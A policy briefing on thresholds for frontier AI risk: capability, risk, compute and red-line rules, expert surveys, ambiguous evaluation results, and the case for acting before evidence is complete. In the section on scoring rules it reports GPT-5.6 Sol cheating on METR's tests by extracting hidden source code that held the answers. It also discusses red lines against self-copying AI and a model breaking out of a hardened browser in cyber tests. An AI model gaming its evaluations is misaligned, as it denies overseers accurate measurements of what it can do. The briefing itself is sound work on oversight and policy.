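Their threshold for cyberattacks is less convincing. It describes a model with "sufficient expertise and ingenuity" to assist in novel or highly sophisticated attacks, and abilities that change attackers' methods faster than defences develop. Elsewhere they say that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict, which seems unlikely with this wording. Nobody could confirm the part about outpacing defences until attackers had used the model. Their eight risk categories also include discrimination and economic disruption, where much of the harm builds up through ordinary use and a test of ability reveals little.

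### Estimated risk

A risk threshold directly limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between limits like these, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

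In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found no AI company that appeared to have a clear limit of this kind. One possible limit they suggest is that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a set amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

They think risk thresholds are better in principle because the limit applies directly to what society cares about. A capability threshold can restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless, or one that no attacker is in a position to use. If different teams write the thresholds for hacking and biology, those thresholds may allow very different amounts of harm without anyone noticing. A common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars lost, makes the difference visible. A company that has fixed its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide that the risk is acceptable once it has a product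 ready to sell. And it can look for the cheapest safeguard that works, since the limit doesn't require a particular one.

The probability of an AI disaster is hard to estimate. Engineers don't check the aviation limit by flying, because a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. They calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts, using decades of records. AI has few recorded disasters, the models change every few months, and one model has more uses than anyone can list. Attackers also adapt and, unlike failing parts, may well wait until they can do the most damage, such as over a holiday weekend.

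The available information is split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and weaknesses in national infrastructure. A developer that wants to release a model also has an incentive to estimate the risk as low, and the uncertainty makes a low estimate easy to defend.

Specialists from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed these problems with AI developers and officials at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some pushed back against the idea that AI is too new for numerical limits, because the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing such limits. The nuclear precedent is a good reason to start collecting data on incidents and near misses, but not to trust a calculation made before the data exist.

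Koessler and colleagues would use the two kinds of threshold together. A regulator or company first states how much risk it will accept. It then works out the ways an ability could lead to harm and finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers can check whether a model has reached it. For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform the choice of threshold but not settle it, and they would give the estimates more weight if they become reliable.

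### Red lines

A red line rules something out whatever safeguards the developer offers. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists proposed several. One, which applies to the network example, is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. They also opposed systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval.

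Such a rule is easy to explain and doesn't require anyone to calculate a probability. But somebody still has to test for the ability and define "serious". The bigger problem is that defenders want much the same skills, so banning the ability would also take away a tool for finding weaknesses. A ban on using AI for unauthorised attacks avoids this, but it is close to existing criminal law and requires nothing of the developer before release. Raman and colleagues point out that if self-copying is the red line, the threshold for action has to be several levels earlier, or the developer will discover the problem only after crossing it. The same applies to other red lines.

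### Where experts disagree

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in September and October 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. Most invitations went to a network of AI experts run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries; the rest went to other AI researchers. A separate public consultation drew 45 people.

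The experts agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56, the highest score in the survey) and that compute alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). They supported capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01). They were lukewarm about having compute thresholds (0.28), the statement that divided them most. The average score was zero on whether a system that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be barred from release.

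Some of the widest gaps were between people who worked for private companies and everyone else.

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to pick out systems for further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |
| Notify an independent public body if a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |

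So the people who would have to comply gave little support to the two proposals with the most developed case: using compute as a first filter and basing capability thresholds on risk limits. Those averages are rough, because only about a fifth of respondents who gave their sector worked for private companies. In the consultation, 26 people wanted compute thresholds combined with other kinds of threshold, three thought compute was enough, and four strongly opposed using it.

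The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and Jonas Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they were. Schuett had also proposed, with two co-authors, using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Respondents answered two years ago, just as reasoning models were arriving.

### One attack, four thresholds

A government might write any of these rules for an AI system that can attack a network unaided. The figures for tested ability and added risk are invented.

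| Threshold | The rule | What a minister would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Developers must notify the regulator of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Who is training very large models, but nothing about hacking |
| Tested ability | Developers must add safeguards if a model takes over a defended test network in more than 5% of attempts | What the model can do in that test, but not whether anyone will misuse it |
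| Added risk | A release must not raise the yearly chance of an attack costing over $1 billion by more than one percentage point | How much danger the release adds, if the estimate is sound |
| Red line | Nobody may release a model that can carry out such an attack unaided | Whether the ban applies, but not how close other models are to it |

A compute rule that covered both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would have treated them alike. A test of ability separates them, because Sol never finished AISI's hardest network test and Astra finished it in every completed run. But AISI's network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show whether Astra had crossed the 5 per cent threshold in the table. A minister who chose the 5 per cent rule would also have to pay for a harder test.

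The 5 per cent figure follows from the limit on added risk. Suppose that releasing the model leads to 200 extra attempts a year against large companies, and that one successful intrusion in 1,000 costs more than $1 billion. If the model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, there will be ten intrusions, and the chance that at least one of them costs more than $1 billion is about 1 per cent, which is the most the limit allows. Now suppose that the developer prevents nine in ten of these attempts by checking its users. The model could then succeed half the time without exceeding the limit. A capability threshold therefore makes sense only for a particular set of safeguards.

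The estimate is weak because it depends heavily on the share of intrusions that cost over $1 billion. If that share is one in 100, rather than one in 1,000, the added risk is nearly 10 per cent. If it is one in 10,000, the added risk is 0.1 per cent. A briefer who presents the 1 per cent figure should show the other two beside it, because nobody has the records to choose between them.

The rule also has to specify the baseline for measuring added risk. Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure the increase in percentage points rather than in relative terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Choosing the baseline is harder. If a developer may compare its model with those already on sale, five releases could each add 0.9 percentage points, and 4.5 in total, without any of them breaking the rule. Raman and colleagues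 call this a slippery slope and reject it for open-weight models in particular. A government could avoid it by measuring every release against the risk at one fixed date.

It may already be too late to draw the red line at the ability to take over a network, because GPT-6 Astra can take over AISI's hardest test network. Banning that ability might mean withdrawing a product that companies already use, and opponents of the ban would object that taking over a simulated network causes no financial loss.

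### How much risk is acceptable

The limit of one percentage point is a judgment about how much danger people should accept in return for the benefits, so no test could have produced it. Countries with equally good engineers make that judgment differently. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison of official limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities considered a yearly likelihood of one in 10,000 unacceptable and one in a million acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss figures were one in a billion and one in 100 billion. The difference in activities hardly explains why the Swiss limits were 100,000 times stricter.

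Regulators have mostly copied limits from other industries or countries. Some have looked at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, and a few have weighed costs against benefits. Maritime regulators, for instance, worked out how much benefit should outweigh the risk of one death, using airline revenue to measure benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than to the company whose model helped to make it.

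Each percentage point in the yearly probability of a loss of $1 billion or more is an expected cost of at least $10 million a year. A finance ministry might think that a small price for a technology that makes the whole economy more productive. A hospital that had to cancel operations during an attack might disagree, and it gets no share of the developer's revenue. Some regulators consider who would be hurt. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Participants at the Paris workshop warned that expressing a limit as a probability can hide how much of it is a value judgment.

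Without a public limit, developers make this choice each time they release a model. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make it. In the OECD survey, respondents firmly rejected leaving thresholds to companies alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected leaving them to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). A panel can advise on the number, but ministers and legislators will have to defend any legally binding limit.

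## Saying where a model stands when tests do not settle it

Once a government has set a limit, someone has to determine whether a particular model exceeds it. Developers who tried to apply their own thresholds often could not tell from test results. In February 2026, more than two years after adopting its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that its capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company did not know whether they had passed it.

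### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its example. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. When models failed those tests, the company could argue that they knew too little to help much with a weapon. It can no longer argue that, but passing the tests doesn't prove that the models know enough to help.

Stronger evidence requires watching people attempt the work, which takes months. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous too, partly because developers had released more powerful models by the time such studies finished. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but found that its doubts were a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

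### What 153 novices managed

Six days before Anthropic's post, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the largest trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to teach themselves five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

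The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so. One more success in the AI group would have almost erased the difference.

This result does not prove that AI gives no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people in either group finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

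To get more out of the data, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing how few people had finished. It estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose that 20 in 100 novices would succeed at some task without AI. The best estimate is then that 28 would succeed with it, but the interval runs from 15 to 52. So AI may have hindered these novices slightly, made no difference, or more than doubled their chances. The model put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5 per cent. (The interval for the main outcome also ends at 2.62, but it starts at 0.24 and surrounds an estimate of 0.79, so the two are easy to mix up.)

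Other results also suggested a modest benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers on the hardest technical choices, and people who used them more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The participants used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. Those models are now well over a year old, and the participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In other respects the trial may overstate how well novices would do, since the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and set separate tasks that were simpler than a whole project. The trial is good evidence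 that in mid-2025 high test scores exaggerated the practical help a beginner would get, but a minister can't use it to judge how much help a beginner would get from a model released in December 2026.

### When the scoring rule decides the number

Tests on computers take hours or days instead of months, but their results can be just as hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught the model cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count the attempts in which the model cheated.

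| How METR counted the attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. If the horizon doubles every four to five months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half or more of progress. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual rule, but under the most generous rule it can do jobs that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

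The best rule depends on the question. Somebody who wants working software should count a stolen answer as a failure. The choice is harder for the network example, because breaking into the part of a system that holds the answers is close to the skill that worries governments. Even then, a model that steals the answer to a 20-hour task hasn't shown that it can do 20 hours of work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It also had little evidence about tasks that long, since only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

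METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the top level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test results, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A developer or tester can therefore say "not passed" without a reliable score, if the model is far enough below the threshold. But OpenAI had supplied those other results, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

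### Four statements that sound alike

Developers have described their models' positions in four ways, and reports of them often run together.

| Statement | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The evidence shows that the model has the ability | GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" in cybersecurity, September 2026 |
| Treated as passed | The developer applies the safeguards without having settled whether the model has the ability | Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's level 3, May 2025 |
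| Cannot rule out | The evidence does not show that the model lacks the ability | Astra, "Critical" in cybersecurity, August 2026 |
| Not passed | The evidence shows that the model falls short | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's level 3, early 2025 |

"Treated as passed" describes a decision about safeguards, while the other three phrases describe evidence. A developer can therefore say both "cannot rule out" and "treated as passed" about the same model, and developers have usually said both at the same time.

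Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a case where tests did not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below it. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before. Anthropic could rule out the need for level 4 safeguards but not level 3, so it switched on the level 3 safeguards and kept testing.

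Anthropic's policy required the higher safeguards both for a model that had reached the threshold and for one that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. If the policy had required proof of danger first, Claude Opus 4 would have gone on sale with the old safeguards. Anthropic also said that it might remove the new safeguards if further tests showed that the model had not reached the threshold. Even interested readers found this position hard to follow. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how the company distinguished a model that had reached level 3 from one that it was treating as if it had.

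OpenAI used similar wording two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry. A model at that level could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who believed that releasing the model without the safeguards for that level would still have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI later described GPT-5 in the same way.

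In cybersecurity, OpenAI made all four statements in less than a year. It said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, did not reach High, but that it expected its models to cross that threshold soon. The *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* said the same of the next coding model. In February 2026, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* announced the first launch that OpenAI would treat as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

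Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dropped the qualification "cannot rule out" the same day, when he posted that this was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026), which appeared within hours, quotes both his post and the company's more careful wording, but explains the designation to readers as OpenAI's belief that the model could meaningfully enable real harm.

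Astra is the clearest case of a company changing its statement about a model as evidence came in. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on the model unless that work met stricter security rules. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

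Several tests, all run by OpenAI, led to the change. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate sessions led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

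A model is "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a whole new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. OpenAI's evidence and its description of Astra in *Safety overview* (2026) mostly concern the first ability. Either ability is enough, so Irregular's report that Astra had no successful attacks on fully hardened targets doesn't contradict the designation. A minister who hears only that Astra is "Critical" may assume that it has both abilities.

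"Cannot rule out" is the vaguest of the four. It would be true of a model with a 2 per cent chance of having the dangerous ability and of one with a 60 per cent chance, which call for different responses. A briefer who is given this statement should ask the developer for a rough probability and for the result that would change its assessment.

### Why a developer might not declare

All these designations came from the companies that had to pay for the safeguards. Williams and Freund describe the problem in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. If reaching a threshold triggers very costly safeguards or a pause, a developer has an incentive not to declare that it has done so. Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, when it also dropped its commitment to pause.

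When the evidence is mixed, a developer can put off a declaration by saying it needs more tests. It can also move the threshold. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the new policy replaced it with a more demanding test. There may be good reasons for the change, but outsiders cannot easily check them when the same company writes the threshold, runs the test and announces the result.

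The record since May 2025 counts somewhat against the objection, because Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly applied safeguards before they had proof. But Anthropic described the cost of its level 3 safeguards as reasonable, and OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring it Critical, having delayed parts of its development and release by some weeks. These cases show that developers will err on the side of caution when the burden is moderate, but not that they would do the same if a declaration meant shelving a product for a year.

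### Earlier warning levels

One proposed remedy is to add earlier levels that are less burdensome to declare. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests tracking the smaller skills a model needs before it can acquire a dangerous one. Developers would report each skill to a government testing body as soon as they found it, before release, and the body would keep the information more secret as the skills got closer to a red line. These skills could also trigger safeguards in stages.

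In the network example, the first level might be taking over a test network that has planted weaknesses and no defenders, the second a hardened network that nobody is watching, and the third a network with a live security team. If a model reached the first level, its developer might only have to tell AISI. At the second, the developer might have to give outside testers access, and full safeguards would apply before a model reached the third. By AISI's published results, Claude Mythos Preview was at the first level in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was at the second. That gap would have given the British government about five months to prepare.

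Since each step adds little burden, a developer has less to gain by hiding it. But more levels mean more borderline cases, and a precursor may be a poor guide to how far away the dangerous ability is. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's single tasks, yet never finished AISI's hardened network. A model might also reach the same result without a supposed precursor. And Apollo Research would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lead the early work to agree on the list, so the companies the list is meant to bind would write its first draft.

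### What an uncertain threshold does to cooperation

Economists have studied a related problem in climate negotiations, where countries agree that warming will become dangerous at some point but don't know where that point is. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had players contribute to a common effort, and all of them suffered a loss if the total fell below a threshold. When the players knew the threshold, they nearly always contributed enough to avoid the loss. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, though uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

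Suppose ten countries must contribute a total of 100 units to avoid a disaster in which each would lose 20. If each contributes 10, they are safe. A country that withholds its share saves 10 but loses 20, so it will contribute as long as it expects the others to. The same is true if the loss could be anything from 10 to 30, because the average is still 20. But if the required total could be anywhere from 50 to 150, with every value equally likely, withholding 10 units raises the chance of disaster by only ten percentage points. This adds 2 to the country's average loss but saves it 10. Each country therefore does better by withholding its share, and if they all do so, disaster is certain.

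In this example, withholding is no longer advantageous once the possible range is narrower than 20 units. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a dividing line of this kind and tested it with players. The players mostly cooperated when the uncertainty was small and failed to when it was large. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* considers signals of an approaching threshold as a possible remedy. If the dividing line is real, such signals help only when they narrow the range enough to cross it, so a slightly better test may not change anyone's behaviour.

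This fits Anthropic's complaint that its doubts gave other companies little reason to join it. But the players were volunteers with small sums at stake. AI also differs from the game because one developer's model might be enough for a serious attack, however careful the others are, while a climate disaster depends on everyone's combined emissions. The games are best used to argue for funding work to locate the threshold. If developers and governments already accept that a successful attack would be very bad, a more precise estimate of the damage will do less to make them cooperate.

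### Words and numbers

Readers can misunderstand even a well-founded judgment. The UN's climate panel uses a fixed scale of probability words, on which "very likely" means more than 90 per cent. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues showed sentences from the panel's reports to people in 24 countries. The vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent, according to Fordham Now. People generally read the panel's words as closer to 50 per cent than intended, for both likely and unlikely events.

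Printing the numbers beside the words helped considerably, and doubled the share of readers who understood the most extreme terms as intended. In a note to the panel, Budescu (2016) recommended giving a range with every term and letting scientists narrow it where their data allowed, for example "likely (65–75%)". This advice is easy to apply to AI. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" stops at about 90 per cent, where the climate panel's "very likely" begins, and a legislator can't be expected to know either scale. The climate panel's scale doesn't include "cannot rule out".

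*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. One of its examples is a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score shows that a model can answer such questions. It doesn't establish that the model can reason at a graduate level, though developers have cited it as evidence of that.

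Take the claim that "AI can now break into well-defended networks". GPT-6.2 Astra's result on AISI's hardest test supports a claim about hardened networks that nobody is watching, and even there 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent. Anything about a real company is a judgment, which needs its own probability and somebody prepared to defend it. With an invented range for that judgment, a briefer could write:

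> As of 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, has taken over AISI's hardest test network unaided in 12 out of 12 runs. We think it likely (60 to 80 per cent) that it could also take over some real company networks, but AISI did not test it against a security team actively defending the network.

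## Making the case for acting before the evidence is complete

A minister who has read a careful statement like that one still has to decide whether to act now or wait for a test against live defenders. The case for acting now usually runs like this:

1. The harm could be severe and hard to reverse.
2. It could arrive faster than a government can make a law.
3. Some measures cost little, or a government can undo them if they prove unnecessary.
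4. A government should therefore put those measures in place beforehand.

People can challenge each of the first three claims. Even if all three are true, the conclusion holds only if the measure works and is worth more now than it would be later. A cheap measure that does nothing wastes money and may reassure people who ought to be worried.

### The evidence dilemma and an older one

The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe arises because AI systems gain abilities faster than researchers can collect and assess evidence about their effects. Waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm, but a government that acts too early may adopt useless or harmful measures that are hard to remove later. While gaps in the science remain, a legislature can require developers to disclose what they know.

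David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, described a similar problem in 1980. While a technology is young, a society can still control it but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is apparent, control has become "costly and slow". This is known as the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control. While a government waits, people may suffer harm, and the government also loses some of its power to act, because companies and public services come to depend on the technology. A government loses much of that power over an open-weight model on the day the model is released.

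Collingridge also proposed a way out, which Genus and Stirling think his readers have neglected (*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He advised decision-makers to keep their options open and prefer choices that they could correct. His "control cost" is the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. If nobody can estimate it, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less. He was writing about technologies such as nuclear power stations and large irrigation schemes, but the same test works for regulations. A reporting duty that lapses after three years has a much lower control cost than a licensing agency with a thousand staff.

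He was also wary of relying on a few experts. In the 1930s one scientist, Kehoe, so dominated research on lead in the environment that his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. A government that lets one laboratory set its AI thresholds could repeat that mistake.

### Whether the harm is severe and irreversible

The network example only partly fits the first claim. A company with good backups can restore its systems after an attack, but it can't undo the copying of medical records. How bad things could get is also uncertain, and the best historical cases are imperfect guides.

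*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested from a group of academics, uses the early internet as one such case. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day, and he tried to stop it but could not. Researchers had identified the underlying weaknesses long before, but policymakers kept responding to single incidents until the insecure design was too widespread to replace.

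This is good evidence that early design mistakes last. It is weaker evidence that they do severe harm, because the internet brought enormous benefits despite its poor security, and stricter rules at the start might have slowed it down. A briefer should also leave out the story's cost figures, which are inconsistent. Bommasani and colleagues put the annual cost to the United States at "millions of dollars" in one sentence and consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP in the next, which would be hundreds of billions.

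Opponents of early rules often point out that the worst harms have never happened. Bommasani and colleagues reply that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. That comparison makes AI forecasts seem more reliable than they are, because physicists can calculate the effects of a bomb, while nobody has a comparable theory of how much damage an AI-run attack would do.

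However, a record without accidents is only weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes that record as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in three. The first claim is only that the harm "could" be severe, which is reasonable, but a minister can't infer from it how likely the harm is.

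### What can change in 24 months

In 2024 Transformer argued for setting up a framework early, because a law that took 24 months after a model became dangerous might come too late. Twenty-four months is a round number, and the EU's AI Act took 40. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/*d*) in 24 months. The table uses doubling times of seven months, close to the long-run trend, and four months, close to the fastest recent estimates.

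| Time to make the law | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |
| 40 months | 53 times | 1,024 times |

Suppose models can handle one-hour tasks when a minister introduces a bill. When the law takes effect two years later, they would handle 11-hour tasks at the slower rate and 64-hour tasks at the faster rate.

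A 64-fold increase in the length of tasks models can complete does not imply a 64-fold increase in danger, and a briefer should not tell a committee that it does. The danger of a network attack may hardly change while models are far from completing one, rise steeply as they get close, and then depend mostly on who has access and how well the victims defend themselves. The growth figures are more useful for estimating whether a law will arrive before the ability it addresses. If an attack takes an expert 20 hours and models start at one-hour tasks, they need a little over four doublings, which take about 30 months at the slower rate and 17 at the faster one. A law that takes 24 months would arrive about six months before the ability at the slower rate and nearly seven months after it at the faster one.

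OpenAI's models have already taken over AISI's hardest test network, so a bill introduced in December 2026 would come too late to precede that ability. It probably won't become law before the first open-weight models of similar strength either, since Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects those during 2027. It might still become law before models can beat a live security team.

Legislators may also start late. *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (2026) presents a simulation in which people judge the importance of two problems partly by copying one another. One problem slowly becomes twice as serious as the other. When people copy one another heavily, they keep neglecting that problem well after it has become the more serious one. The simulation leaves out elections, journalists and disasters, so it can't show how long a real legislature would take. But legislators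 can take years to require even a simple device with clear benefits. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States did not require it in new cars until 1968.

Opponents can use the speed of AI as an argument against early laws too. Technical details written into a statute two years ahead may no longer fit, as has already happened with thresholds based on training compute. Legislatures can also pass emergency laws in days, although by then the harm has happened and there is little time to consult anyone.

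This objection counts against fixing the details early, but much less against deciding early who may demand information, who may order safeguards, and how a legislature or court can overrule them. Those decisions take a long time to negotiate and depend little on how the next model works. Transformer similarly favoured a law that made companies keep their own safety commitments but did not specify what those commitments should contain.

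### How likely the harm would have to be

Suppose, for illustration, a measure costs $2 billion a year and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss by a fifth. If the yearly chance of the loss is *p* without the measure, then the measure saves *p* × 0.2 × $1 trillion a year on average, or *p* × $200 billion. This exceeds the measure's cost whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. If the loss would be $100 billion, the break-even chance is 10 per cent.

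| Yearly cost and effect of the measure | Break-even chance, $1 trillion loss | Break-even chance, $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion, cuts the chance by a half | 0.4% | 4% |
| $2 billion, cuts the chance by a fifth | 1% | 10% |
| $2 billion, cuts the chance by a twentieth | 4% | 40% |
| $10 billion, cuts the chance by a fifth | 5% | 50% |

An official can estimate the cost of a proposed measure from similar regulations, but the size of the loss, its likelihood and the effect of the measure are all guesses. Under plausible guesses, the break-even chance, meaning the likelihood of loss at which the measure's expected benefit equals its cost, ranges from under 1 per cent to 50 per cent.

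Casper and colleagues quote two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from highly advanced AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. That is a good reason to keep a single confident probability out of a briefing. The break-even sum doesn't need one. A legislator only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 1 per cent, which is easier, and two people who disagree can see which guess they disagree about.

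This calculation is also easy to abuse. If a briefer raises the assumed loss to $100 trillion, the same measure pays for itself even when the yearly chance of that loss is one in 10,000, and a large enough loss will justify almost any measure. Briefers should therefore base the loss on a specific event that the audience can examine, such as a week-long failure of a country's payment system, and use an estimate from people who run such systems.

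Some of the sum's omissions make the measure look better than it is. The $2 billion may cover only compliance costs and omit the value lost by delaying products, including tools that help defenders. The effects of several measures also can't simply be added together. Two measures that each cut the chance by a fifth together cut it by 36 per cent, not 40, and by less if they prevent the same attacks. A measure can even increase the risk if it drives developers to countries with weaker rules.

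Other omissions from the calculation make the spending look less worthwhile than it is. The same spending may prevent ordinary crime. A loss of $1 trillion may be more than ten times as bad as one of $100 billion if it closes hospitals. The calculation also leaves out the value of what a government learns. A year of test results may prevent no attacks but show that a much more expensive measure is unnecessary.

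Bommasani and colleagues recommend the Stern Review, a study of climate change for the British government, as an example of using projections under uncertainty. The review put the cost of cutting emissions at about 1 per cent of global GDP a year and the cost of inaction at 5 per cent, possibly rising to 20. But its economists could draw on decades of climate science. Presenting AI projections in the same format would make guesses look like findings unless each guess were labelled as one.

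### Measures the argument supports

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because many of these rules produce the missing evidence.

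The distinction is useful but doesn't settle every case. An emergency power is only a procedure until a minister uses it, and a mandatory test that takes six months delays a product much as a pause would. It is safer to ask how much harm each measure would do if the danger turns out to be small.

| Measure | Cost if the danger turns out to be small | Does the argument support it now? |
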